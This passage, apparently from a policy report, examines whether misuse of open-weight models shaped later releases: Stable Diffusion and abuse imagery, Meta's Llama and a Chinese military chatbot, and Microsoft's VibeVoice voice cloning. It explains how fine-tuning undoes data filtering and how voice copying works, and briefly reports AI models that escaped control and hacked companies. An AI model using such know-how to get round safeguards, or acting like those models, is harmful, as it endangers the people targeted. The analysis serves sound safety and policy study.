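Stability also could not make people move to the new versions. At the end of 2023, the Stanford researchers still called version 1.5 "the most popular model for generating explicit imagery". Thorn reported in 2024 that offender communities on the dark web most often made abuse imagery with models built on version 1.5 and further trained on adult pornography. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which runs Canada's hotline for reporting online child sexual exploitation, said of version 1.5, "We can't take that back" (O'Brien and Hadero,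 *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*, 2023).

Filtering the training data for version 2.0 probably made abuse imagery harder to produce with that version. It may have done little to reduce the total amount of such imagery, because offenders could keep using the earlier version. Researchers also later got 2.x models to produce sexually explicit images despite the filter.

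### Would removing pictures of children have worked better?

Mostaque had presented two options, and Stability chose to remove explicit content. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested the other option, removing pictures of children, in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They first compared more than 20 automatic methods for finding these pictures in a dataset. The best found 94% of them, which would still leave millions in a dataset of billions of images.

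They then trained image models from scratch on filtered data. For legal and ethical reasons, they did not try to produce anything sexual and instead tested whether the models could draw a child wearing glasses, which also requires combining two ideas. Filtering made this somewhat harder for someone who could only type requests, and the children in the resulting pictures looked older. Filtering made almost no difference to someone who could fine-tune the model, because fine-tuning could restore the missing idea even when the filtering had been perfect.

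The researchers concluded that current methods of filtering children out of training data give limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones. They proposed a standard for open-weight models under which altering one for a harmful purpose should take about as much effort as training a new model. Existing methods of alteration take far less. Filtering also damaged ordinary uses. For example, the filtered models had trouble drawing playgrounds, and had trouble drawing young women when asked for a "mother".

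*Deep Ignorance* had found that language models trained on filtered text could resist extensive later tampering. The two results are compatible if teaching a model specialist biology takes much more training than teaching it what a child looks like. Data filtering can protect against some kinds of misuse much better than others, even when the method is similar.

Creţu and colleagues tested removing images of children rather than explicit images, partly because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". Their experiment therefore does not prove that Stability's filter was useless. But the weakness they found with open weights also applies to Stability's approach, and Mostaque had told users they could fine-tune explicit content back in.

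Child-safety organisations nonetheless recommend keeping pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. In 2024 Stability was one of ten companies that committed to child-safety principles drawn up by the non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human. By then offenders' use of Stable Diffusion was well documented, but Stability had already been filtering its data for over a year.

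### The audit of LAION-5B

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse. Researchers had thought that image models could produce such material only by combining adult pornography with innocent pictures of children. Some models had apparently also learned from pictures of real abuse.

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes how Thiel searched the dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). His main tool was PhotoDNA, which turns a picture into a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. This cannot find images that nobody has reported before, so Thiel also used classifiers and looked for pictures that closely resembled the known ones. The researchers never viewed the images. They reported matches to the US clearing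 house for such material, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

News reports gave different totals, probably because they counted suspected and confirmed images differently. O'Brien and Hadero reported more than 3,200 suspected images. The Verge's *AI image training dataset found to include child sexual abuse imagery* (2023) reported at least 1,679 illegal images, and Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reported over 1,000. Even the highest figure is less than one image in 1.8 million in the dataset. Thiel's group thought the images were still likely to affect what the models could produce, partly because some victims appeared many times.

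LAION took its datasets offline the day before Stanford published the report. 404 Media found public chats in which LAION's leaders had discussed much earlier that the datasets might contain such images. In August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version, after deleting more than 2,000 links with help from Stanford and child-protection groups in Canada and Britain.

The audit had no comparable effect on Stability. The company replied that it hosted only filtered versions of Stable Diffusion and had been removing unsafe content since it took over development. This was true from version 2.0 onwards, and the strict filter may well have caught many of the illegal images by accident. Stability had introduced that filter 13 months before the audit, so the audit could not have prompted it.

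Thiel found a fault in the training data that would have existed even if nobody had made a harmful picture with the model, so this also wasn't misuse in the sense used here. Such faults can affect a release decision before any misuse occurs. In 2022, for example, Google decided not to make public Imagen, an image model built using a LAION dataset, after an audit of the data found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes.

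### Why Runway took down version 1.5

Thiel also recommended that websites stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion for download, particularly where people often used them to make abusive images. Runway nevertheless kept version 1.5 on its Hugging Face page for another eight months, removing it in August 2024, the day before LAION announced the cleaned dataset. The company called the removal a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

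That explanation may be true, since the model was nearly two years old and Stability had released several better ones. But critics had been working to get it removed. In May 2024 David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and David Willner were planning an essay about the use of version 1.5 for abuse imagery and hosting sites' role in distributing the model. Thorn advised on the project for several months. Harris also asked Runway why the model was still publicly available, and the company took it down days later. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) raised the possibility that this misuse led to the removal.

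The misuse was well documented by then, and the timing seems unlikely to have been a coincidence. Runway may have been planning to retire the model and hurried because of Harris's question, or it may have wanted to avoid bad publicity from the essay. In either case, misuse probably contributed through outside pressure, though Runway never said so.

Removing an old model is different from changing a new one. Like Microsoft's withdrawal of WizardLM 2, the removal didn't affect the copies people already had. Other people re-uploaded version 1.5 to Hugging Face in September 2024, on a page for "legacy deprecated" models. In November 2025 that page showed 2.36 million downloads.

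To catch such copies, Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn had suggested that technology companies share fingerprints of misused models, as they already do for known abuse images. A hosting site could then recognise an unaltered copy as soon as someone uploaded it, but an altered copy would have a different fingerprint unless the method could allow for small changes.

### Three sets of terms

Stability's licences have a different history from its training data. The first, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, came with version 1.4. It allowed free commercial use but prohibited what Brooks summarised as "unlawful, exploitative, or misleading use". Anyone who passed the model on had to include the same terms. Public misuse cannot explain these restrictions, because they were already in place when the public first got the weights. Revenue does not explain them either, because nobody had to pay for the licence.

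Version 2.0 came with a slightly updated licence of the same type. The developers had originally taken the misuse section of its model card from the card for another image model, DALL-E Mini, and had already used it for version 1. A note says that the section "applies in the same way" to version 2. The section lists impersonating people without their consent and showing sexual content to people who have not agreed to see it, but does not mention children. It therefore gives no sign that Stability had learned anything from three months of public use, even though the company had just retrained the model because of one particular kind of abuse.

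The terms changed much more with Stable Diffusion 3. When Stability published the weights of its medium-sized version in June 2024, the free licence covered only non-commercial use. After users complained, the company replaced it in July with a licence that was also free for businesses with annual revenue under $1 million. Larger businesses had to buy a licence. Stability plainly made this change to earn money, since a business's revenue is a good guide to what it can pay but a poor guide to whether its staff will make harmful pictures. Sacra's *Stability AI's Open-Core B2B2C Model*, an investment research page, lists as one of Stability's sources of income the licences for larger customers that run the models on their own systems.

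Stability also revised its separate acceptable use policy in July 2025 to forbid sexually explicit content in general. Child abuse imagery was already illegal, and the earlier terms prohibited unlawful uses, so the main effect was to ban pornography that is legal in many countries. The ban fits the misuse reported since 2022, and it brings in no direct revenue. But Stability also sells its models through Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, and corporate customers may prefer a supplier with no connection to pornography. New laws against sexual deepfakes gave it another reason. Misuse probably contributed, at least by making such laws and customers' concerns more likely, but there is no good evidence that a particular case led to the change.

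The ban has little effect on version 1.5, the model that offenders prefer. Runway had released it under the original licence, which cannot be revoked, and people already breaking the criminal law were unlikely to stop because of new licence terms.

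## How Meta responded to the LLaMA leak and to military use of Llama

The weights of Meta's language model LLaMA leaked within days of the company offering the model to researchers in early 2023. Meta then published the weights of Llama 2 for almost anyone to download. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had built an intelligence tool from a Llama model, and Meta later opened Llama to the US military. Meta widened access after both events, whereas Stability AI had tried to make its second model harder to misuse. It is not obvious that misuse had much to do with Meta's decisions.

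### The Galactica demo and the LLaMA leak

In November 2022 Meta released an online demo of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, and took it down after three days. Users had shown that it would write fluent but false science with invented references. Most of them were testing the model, not trying to deceive anyone, so this was closer to a failed public test than to observed misuse. Meta withdrew only the demo, and people could still download the weights.

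Three months after Galactica, Meta was more careful with LLaMA, a family of four models with up to 65 billion parameters. Researchers had to apply for the weights and agree to use them non-commercially, which Meta said was meant to prevent misuse. Meta had already used a similar restriction before Galactica, when it limited the largest version of its OPT model to approved researchers in May 2022, so the LLaMA restriction was not necessarily a response to Galactica.

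Meta's limits on access to LLaMA also failed. Within days, someone put the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central server to shut down, because users download pieces of a file from one another. In June 2023, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on a subcommittee on technology law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the company should have expected this.

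The senators had few examples of actual misuse. People had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. Stanford University researchers had built a chatbot, Alpaca, from LLaMA, then taken the chatbot down because it gave false and troubling answers. The most worrying example came from a test in which ChatGPT refused to write a note pretending to be someone's son in need of money, but LLaMA wrote it. The senators found it "easy to imagine" spammers and cybercriminals adopting the model, but did not report that any had.

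They also asked whether the leak had changed Meta's plans for sharing models, and whether Meta had considered offering an API instead. Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter, according to VentureBeat, but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach to AI".

### Did the leak influence Llama 2?

On 18 July 2023, six weeks after the letter, Meta released Llama 2. Unlike with LLaMA, anyone who accepted the licence could download the weights and use them commercially, although companies with more than 700 million users needed Meta's permission.

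Meta started training Llama 2 in January 2023, before the first LLaMA came out, so the leak was not the reason it built the model. But the leak could still have affected how Meta released it. Alpaca and similar chatbots showed that outside developers wanted a model like LLaMA, and Meta's attempt to choose its users had failed in about a week. If Meta had limited Llama 2 to approved researchers, it would have given up many of the benefits of openness and might have gained little control.

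Meta also had a commercial motive. According to the senators, its chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success. OpenAI and Google were selling access to closed models, and a free alternative could draw developers away from them.

Llama 2 had safeguards that LLaMA lacked. Meta trained the chat versions to refuse harmful requests and attached an acceptable use policy that banned uses including fraud, violence and military applications. These changes fit the senators' complaints quite closely. But ChatGPT had made refusal training normal by then, and businesses would have expected it in a chatbot they could offer to customers. Meta also published versions of Llama 2 without this training.

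Misuse of LLaMA seems to have had little effect on Meta's decision to release Llama 2. The reported cases were minor, and Meta defended the release by arguing that more people could build on an open model and find and fix its faults. OpenAI had treated the apparent lack of misuse of GPT-2 as a reason to continue its release. Meta did not make that argument for Llama 2, though publishing it would surely have been harder if scammers had spent the spring using LLaMA to write letters posing as people's sons.

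### How Chinese military researchers built ChatBIT

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) described ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence work, in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, a paper in a Chinese defence journal. Open-source intelligence is intelligence gathered from public material such as news sites, and is unrelated to open-source software. Two of the six authors worked at the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Three were at the Beijing Institute of Technology and one at Minzu University.

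Published accounts disagree about which Meta model the team used. Pomfret and Pang (2024) named Llama 2 13B in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, the Reuters story that made ChatBIT widely known, but they dated the model's release to February 2023, five months before Llama 2 came out. Cheung (2024) also connected ChatBIT with Llama 2 in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, but gave the original LLaMA's training size of one trillion tokens and cited the paper that introduced that model.

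The ChatBIT paper itself names LLaMA-13B, the 13-billion-parameter version of the original LLaMA. The team also compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a chatbot other researchers had built from the same model. ChatBIT was therefore almost certainly built from the model that leaked in 2023, and no safeguard in Llama 2 or later models could have prevented it. The team may have used leaked weights or a copy from an approved researcher, but no public evidence shows which.

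Zhang and colleagues say general-purpose language models invented too many facts for intelligence work. To reduce this, they collected about 100,000 military dialogue records online and fine-tuned LLaMA on them. Cheung, citing their paper among others, describes low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that takes relatively little computing power. It keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains only some small added matrices (grids of numbers).

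A typical matrix in LLaMA-13B is 5,120 by 5,120, or about 26 million numbers. LoRA can represent a change to it as the product of two thin matrices, one 5,120 by 8 and the other 8 by 5,120. Together they hold about 82,000 numbers, or 0.3% as many, which makes fine-tuning practical for a university laboratory.

### How useful was it to the Chinese military?

Zhang and colleagues tested how well ChatBIT and Vicuna answered questions about military matters. They used BLEU and ROUGE, automatic scores that compare a model's wording with a reference answer. ChatBIT's BLEU score was 2.4 points higher than Vicuna's. Its ROUGE scores were also higher, by 3.2 points for single words, 2.3 for pairs of words and 1.6 for longer sequences.

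These scores measure similarity of wording rather than accuracy. If the reference answer is "The laboratory is in Maryland", then "The laboratory is in Nevada" matches four of its five words and scores well. ChatBIT also had an advantage because it was trained on military dialogues. The results show that fine-tuning made its answers more like the reference answers, but they provide little evidence about whether an intelligence officer could rely on it.

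Reuters made ChatBIT sound much more impressive than it was by reporting that it had outperformed models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. The figure came from Vicuna's developers, who had said that their model reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4. ChatBIT had beaten Vicuna on a narrow set of military questions, and nobody had shown that it came close to GPT-4.

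Cheung, who studies Chinese technology at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, took ChatBIT more seriously. In one example from the paper, ChatBIT correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory, while Vicuna got the answer wrong. Cheung thought the tool appeared successful in demonstrations and reported that the Chinese researchers considered it ready for military question-answering and operational support. But the developers had chosen the examples, and Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do. The paper did not make clear whether anyone had put it into service.

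Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most such models. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Chinese team was fine-tuning a model that Meta had already trained on a trillion tokens, and fine-tuning needs far less data than training from scratch. Pineau also had an obvious interest in downplaying the matter. Still, ChatBIT looks more like a research prototype than a working military system.

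Cheung found another such project, in which researchers at AVIC, a Chinese state-owned aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to plan the jamming of enemy radar. Llama chose the overall settings, and other AI programs made quick adjustments during a simulated fight. The researchers reported that their system's performance score rose by about 25% to 31%. Researchers linked to the state arms company NORINCO were exploring Llama 2 for simulated soldiers in training exercises. Llama 2's terms plainly banned military use, so these projects count as observed misuse whether or not they led to a weapon.

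### Meta's reply and the opening to the US military

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". A Meta representative told Mobile World Live that the alleged role of "a single and outdated version" of an open-source model was irrelevant, given what China was already doing itself.

On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters story, Meta announced that US agencies and contractors could use Llama for defence and national security. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) wrote on Meta's behalf that it was working with 14 companies, including the arms makers Lockheed Martin and Anduril. Oracle was using Llama to help aircraft technicians work through maintenance documents. Scale AI was fine-tuning it for tasks such as planning operations and finding adversaries'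 weaknesses.

Meta soon extended the offer to government agencies and contractors in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, it told Mobile World Live. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, along with institutions of NATO and the European Union.

The acceptable use policy had forbidden use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Deccan Herald described the announcement as an exception to that policy, which seems right. Meta kept the ban in the written policies for later Llama models. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* includes an entry for government agencies and their partners who are unsure whether the terms permit their use, which suggests they can seek permission separately.

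A contractor such as Lockheed Martin could now use Llama for military work that the policy had banned. The ban still applied to the Academy of Military Science, which could ignore it as before. Meta's announcement included no new checks on who downloaded Llama and no new technical safeguards.

It is hard to see what would have stopped the Chinese researchers. Filtering military material out of the training data would probably not have helped much, because the ChatBIT team supplied its own. Meta could have barred Chinese institutions from using later models. Its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* already bars companies based in the European Union from using its multimodal models (models that handle images as well as text), though not the end users of products that contain them. But Cheung called Llama's existing restrictions "paper tigers", and a ban based on location would also mainly stop people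 who obey licences.

Withholding the weights of future models would have been a stronger measure, but it would not have fully prevented military use. In *Artificial Eyes*, a study of AI in Chinese military intelligence, Haver (2025) found a patent application in which an Academy of Military Science institute discussed using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model. A Chinese state shipbuilder's research institute had also asked for a tool that worked through an OpenAI interface. OpenAI could at least cut off such users if it identified them.

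### Had Meta already planned the change?

Meta was probably planning its policy change before the Reuters story appeared. Reuters published on a Friday and Meta made its announcement the following Monday, and it could hardly have recruited 14 partners over a weekend. Clegg also described some of the partners' work as already under way, and wrote that Lockheed Martin "has incorporated" Llama into its AI development system. Lockheed Martin published its own statement with comments from its chief technology officer and from Clegg, which would have taken some preparation.

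This evidence is indirect, since Meta has not published a record of when it made the decision. Meta probably knew about ChatBIT before Reuters published the story, because Reuters had interviewed Montgomery for it, so the company may have had days or weeks to bring an announcement forward. But partnerships like these usually take longer to arrange than a reply to a news story.

Meta did not link the two events. Clegg's article does not mention ChatBIT or the PLA's use of Llama. He describes China as a competitor developing its own open models and argues that the world should build on American ones instead. If American models became the standard, Meta would benefit along with the United States.

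Meta was also defending its right to publish weights at all. US officials and security experts were debating whether companies should release models that foreign militaries could use. Meyer (2024), in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, linked the announcement to this debate. Llama's use by defence agencies and arms companies gave Meta a good answer to critics who called open weights a threat to national security.

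ChatBIT may have made that answer more urgent. Before the announcement, Chinese researchers had ignored the ban on military use, while American contractors had every reason to respect it. Meta could reasonably have decided to help its own country's forces instead of trying to enforce the ban against China's. But Meta would probably have made the change anyway, and the Chinese misuse better explains the timing and presentation of the change than the decision to make it.

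### Llama after ChatBIT

Meta published the weights of Llama 3.3 in December 2024, five weeks after the Reuters story, and the weights of two Llama 4 models in April 2025. The licences remained broadly similar. Llama 4's policy included an address for reporting forbidden uses, but Meta had already included the same address with Llama 3.2 in September 2024, so it wasn't a response to ChatBIT.

In a July 2024 essay, Zuckerberg had already rejected the main argument for a stricter response, which was to keep Meta's models from China. He wrote that closing them would not work and would only put the United States and its allies at a disadvantage. The ChatBIT paper had come out a month earlier, though he may not have known about it. Meta was therefore following its existing position when it kept publishing weights after the misuse became public.

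Chinese military researchers remained interested in Llama. In December 2024, a month after Meta's announcement, the Academy of Military Science's information research centre filed a patent application for a tool to turn English-language websites into Chinese news briefs. Haver found that the application referred to Llama and several other models as possible starting points. One of the applicants was Geng Guotong, who had also worked on ChatBIT. The application shows that Meta's objections had not deterred these researchers from considering Llama, though it does not prove that anyone built the tool.

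A better supply of Chinese models drew the PLA away from Llama. Haver found more than 150 references to DeepSeek in military and defence-industry purchasing records between February and late May 2025, although some records appeared more than once. DeepSeek had released its V3 and R1 models a few months earlier. Military buyers could now get a strong open-weight model from a Chinese company, so any restriction Meta might still add to Llama mattered less.

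Zuckerberg sounded more cautious in July 2025, when he wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that AI much more capable than people would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan reported this as a possible sign that Meta would publish less (*Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose’*, 2025).

The remark concerned the risks of future models, not anything people had done with Llama. Zuckerberg had made a similar point in an April 2024 interview, when he said Meta would stop publishing weights if a model's abilities changed in a way that made it irresponsible to continue. By July 2025 Meta was also spending heavily to catch up with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which gave it a stronger financial reason to keep its best work private.

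### The Muse models

In 2026 Meta moved from Llama to a new family of models called Muse and withheld the weights of the first one, Muse Spark. According to PulseAugur's *Meta keeps Muse Spark AI closed due to safety concerns*, an automated news summary and so a fairly weak source, Meta worried that people might use the model for chemical or biological harm. If that is right, fear of misuse changed a release decision at Meta, which had published weights for every main Llama generation since 2023. But the fear was about what Muse Spark could do, and neither the Tinder users of 2023 nor the builders of ChatBIT had caused chemical or biological harm.

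Meta soon opened part of the family. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a personal computer. Zuckerberg also published an essay arguing that a few companies or governments should not control advanced AI, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) reports. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, objected that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times. Aguirre was describing models that had got out of control, so these incidents are closer to accidents than to misuse.

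Two months later, Meta published the weights of a much larger model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that it has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. The model is a version of Muse Spark 1.2 (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026), which Meta had been offering to developers since August. Meta kept its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary.

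| Model | Weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | Published in August 2026 | Apache 2.0, with a usage policy |
| Muse Spark Open | Published in October 2026 | Meta's own licence, free for many developers but with commercial limits |
| Muse Wonder | Withheld | Proprietary |

Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because, it said, open weights carried "their own considerations". It also said the model met the release thresholds in its safety framework. Someone who downloads the model can still fine-tune it, and Meta's announcement explains which software to use. Meta did not say that misuse of Llama had prompted the extra training, and it did not name any particular case.

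In *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Kitson (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, cited security and performance as reasons for keeping Muse Wonder closed. Those may be his real reasons, but Meta's terms also get tighter as its models become more valuable. It published the smallest model under a permissive licence, put commercial limits on a larger one and kept the most advanced closed. A company that wanted developers to adopt its technology, but also wanted to charge for its best model, might have made the same choices even if nobody had misused Llama.

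## How Microsoft withdrew VibeVoice and redesigned its successor

VibeVoice is a Microsoft model that turns a written script into a spoken conversation and can copy a person's voice from a recording. Microsoft published it in August 2025 and withdrew much of it within two weeks, saying that people had misused it. Voice copying was the feature most obviously open to misuse, and in December Microsoft released a smaller model without the part users would need to copy a new voice. Unlike Meta, which had never tied a Llama release to what people did with an earlier one, Microsoft reported misuse of an open-weight model and then changed the next release, though it gave almost no details.

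### How VibeVoice copies a voice

*VibeVoice Technical Report* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for making podcasts and audiobooks that can produce up to 90 minutes of speech with as many as four speakers. Older systems could make long conversations only by joining separately generated lines, and the speakers often didn't take turns naturally.

A VibeVoice user supplies a script and a voice sample for each speaker. The model's acoustic tokenizer has an encoder, which compresses a recording into short lists of numbers, and a decoder, which turns such lists back into sound. The audio contains 24,000 measurements per second, and the encoder reduces every 3,200 of them to one list, so a ten-second voice sample becomes 75 lists. Ninety minutes of speech becomes 40,500, few enough for a language model to handle in one run.

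VibeVoice puts the compressed samples before the script and labels both by speaker. A language model (Qwen2.5, with either 1.5 or 7 billion parameters) uses them to predict what should come next. A smaller component uses that prediction to produce new lists of numbers, starting from random noise and refining it in ten steps. The decoder then converts these lists into speech. Because the samples come first, the model continues in the same voices without having to be trained on each new speaker.

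A fraudster with a recording of someone's daughter could write a plea for money and have VibeVoice read it in her voice. Peng and colleagues themselves warned of impersonation, fraud and disinformation. They also had 24 people each listen to about six hours of generated conversation. The 7-billion-parameter version (7B) got an average realism score of 3.71, slightly above the 3.55 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro speech model. The test compared VibeVoice only with other speech models, so it doesn't show how often listeners would mistake a copied voice for the real person.

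Microsoft released VibeVoice for research only. The original model card survives on Microsoft's *VibeVoice*, a re-uploaded copy of the 7B model. In the card, Microsoft prohibited copying a real person's voice without recorded consent, whether for satire, advertising, ransom or getting past a voice check. It also said it had added a spoken disclaimer and an inaudible watermark to every audio file. But it released the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the software.

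### The withdrawal

Microsoft's GitHub page for the project, *VibeVoice* (2025), dates the release to 25 August 2025. The 7B version's weights followed on 26 August, according to vibevoice-community (2025), a volunteer project that maintains a copy of the code. The volunteers made their backup on 4 September, after Microsoft had removed the original code and models. On 5 September Microsoft restored the page without the code and added a notice that it had "discovered instances" of people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent".

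AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, which describes another copy, dates the removal of the 7B model to 5 September. The volunteers' date seems more likely, because they made their backup in response to the removal. Either way, VibeVoice had been public for less than two weeks.

The notice is vague about what people had done. Microsoft's list of out-of-scope uses included ransom calls, but also harmless uses such as generating background music or speech in an unsupported language. Read literally, the notice could refer to harmless uses alone. Microsoft probably wouldn't have withdrawn a model over those, and it later gave a blunter explanation. By April 2026, it had replaced the installation instructions in *VibeVoice-TTS*, its guide to the original model, with the line "Disabled due to widespread misuse." That line was still there in September 2026.

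"Widespread" is stronger than "instances", but Microsoft still named no case, victim or number, and did not explain how it had found the misuse. Microsoft said in the original model card that it logged requests to the model in scrambled form to detect abuse, and that it was publishing summary statistics every quarter. The logs probably covered only Microsoft's online demo. If they were its source, some or all of the misuse may have happened on Microsoft's servers rather than with downloaded weights. Microsoft could equally have seen fake recordings online or received complaints at the contact address in the model card.

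### The two versions of the notice

In the first version of the notice, Microsoft said it had disabled the repository (the project's online folder of code) "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". No developer could meet that condition for a voice-copying model that people can download, so the statement, taken literally, ruled out ever bringing VibeVoice back in its original form.

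The later version, still dated 5 September 2025, reads "we have removed the VibeVoice-TTS code from this repository". It omits the condition Microsoft had set for bringing the code back, so someone who first visited the page in 2026 would have seen no sign that there had been one.

Microsoft changed the wording between 9 December 2025 and February 2026. The first date is that of the latest entry on a page that still carried the first version, and by February Microsoft was using the second. The change may have been simple housekeeping, since Microsoft was using the same repository to publish the new model in December and the statement that it had disabled the repository was no longer true. Microsoft's separate project page still had the first version in May 2026, which suggests that the company was not trying very hard to hide the promise.

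Microsoft no longer said what would have to change before the speech code returned. It could have corrected the notice and still kept the condition, for example by writing that the code would stay offline until it had found a way to prevent impersonation. A year after the withdrawal, the code had not returned.

### Which weights stayed online

Microsoft withdrew the 7B weights but kept the smaller version's weights available. In August 2026, Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B* download page on Hugging Face had the same weights files that the company had uploaded a year earlier. The volunteers had reported that Microsoft removed its "models", in the plural, so it may have hidden this page for a time and then restored the same files.

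Model weights can't run without supporting code, so Microsoft made the 1.5B version harder to use for anyone who relied on the official page when it removed that code. But the MIT licence allowed the volunteers to keep publishing the code, and they also added tools for fine-tuning VibeVoice on a new voice, so anyone who found their page could still use the model to copy voices.

Microsoft did not explain why it treated the two sizes differently. The 7B version was better at imitating voices in long conversations. Peng and colleagues used software that scores how alike two voices are, and the 7B version scored 0.692 to the 1.5B version's 0.548. But on short English clips the 1.5B version scored 0.689, and a scam call may need only a few sentences. Microsoft therefore kept the weights of a fairly good voice imitator online, which is odd if the misuse was as widespread as it later said.

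The larger model also remained easy to get. Someone had uploaded a copy to Hugging Face on 4 September. By August 2026, an account there called vibevoice, which does not belong to Microsoft, offered a version of the 7B model that included voice copying and worked with Transformers, a widely used software library. This made the withdrawn model easier to run than when Microsoft published it. Microsoft had removed the original too late to stop the copies, as it had with WizardLM 2 a year earlier.

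### A successor with fixed voices

On 3 December 2025 Microsoft released VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B, built on a language model with half a billion parameters. It can produce about ten minutes of speech from one speaker. Its main attraction is speed, as it starts speaking about 300 milliseconds after it receives text and can begin before the rest arrives. A chatbot could therefore use it to start speaking an answer while still generating the end.

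Users of this model choose from voices that Microsoft prepared and can't give it a recording to imitate. Microsoft wrote that it supplied the voices in an embedded format "to mitigate deepfake risks and ensure low latency for the first speech chunk". Anyone who needed a different voice had to contact its team.

To prepare a voice, Microsoft ran a sample through the whole model once and saved a file of the numbers that the model computed while processing it. The user's computer loads this file, and the model continues as if it had just processed the sample. This saves time because the computer doesn't have to process a recording before generating the first word.

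Making such a file for a new voice requires the encoder, which Microsoft left out. According to the model card, Microsoft "removed acoustic tokenizer to avoid users creating embedding on their own". It must have kept the tokenizer's decoder, because the model needs it to produce sound. The volunteers added support for the new model a day after its release and noted that it could not copy voices for now.

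The rest of the model probably kept the ability to imitate voices. Microsoft reported a voice-similarity score of 0.633 on the same set of short English clips, not far below the 1.5B version's 0.689. The test measures how well a model speaks in the voice of a sample, so Microsoft's researchers, who had the encoder, could evidently still give it new voices. Withholding a component is a stronger safeguard than a written ban, because a user has to find or rebuild the missing part rather than just ignore the ban, but it is weaker than training a model that cannot imitate people at all.

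Microsoft also tightened the terms. The new model card forbids attempts to disable or bypass the safeguards, including the watermark, and the old card had no such ban. Microsoft may have added it because people had been stripping the watermark or the spoken disclaimer from the first model's output, but it could as easily be a standard clause that Microsoft forgot to include in the old card. The new card also omits the old one's claim about logging requests.

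### VibeVoice in 2026

In mid-December 2025, Microsoft expanded the new model's set of voices to cover nine more languages and 11 more styles of English. AEmotion Studio later counted 25 preset voices in all, but Microsoft's public releases still gave users no way to add their own.

In January 2026 Microsoft released VibeVoice-ASR, which transcribes speech instead of generating it. It can transcribe up to an hour of recorded speech, showing who spoke, when, and what they said. In August Microsoft followed it with a compressed version for ordinary computer processors, described in *VibeVoice-ASR-BitNet Technical Report* (2026).

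| Model | What it does | Microsoft's weights in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| VibeVoice-1.5B | Up to 90 minutes of speech, four speakers, copies voices | Available, but without Microsoft's code for running them |
| VibeVoice-Large (7B) | Up to 45 minutes of speech, four speakers, copies voices | Withdrawn |
| VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B | About ten minutes of speech, one speaker, preset voices | Available |
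| VibeVoice-ASR | Transcribes up to 60 minutes of speech | Available |

This turn towards speech recognition is poor evidence that misuse changed what Microsoft released. A transcription model cannot impersonate anyone, so the change would suit a company worried about deepfakes, but Microsoft gave no safety reason for it. Recognition is also a natural next project for a team that already had a good way to compress speech. Microsoft did not treat the acoustic tokenizer as too dangerous to publish in any form, since Hugging Face's *VibeVoice Acoustic Tokenizer* (2026) lists one on Microsoft's account.

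### Did the misuse change the design?

Before Microsoft withdrew VibeVoice, the original model card listed a 0.5B streaming version as "on the way". Misuse therefore did not lead Microsoft to build this successor and could only have affected how Microsoft released it.

The first of the four questions is whether people misused the model after release, and the evidence that they did is Microsoft's own statement. The statement deserves some weight, because Microsoft had little to gain by announcing that people were abusing a product it had just launched. But outsiders can't check it or tell whether the misuse was impersonation or something else. The second question is easier to answer, because the first VibeVoice accepted any recording and Realtime-0.5B accepted none.

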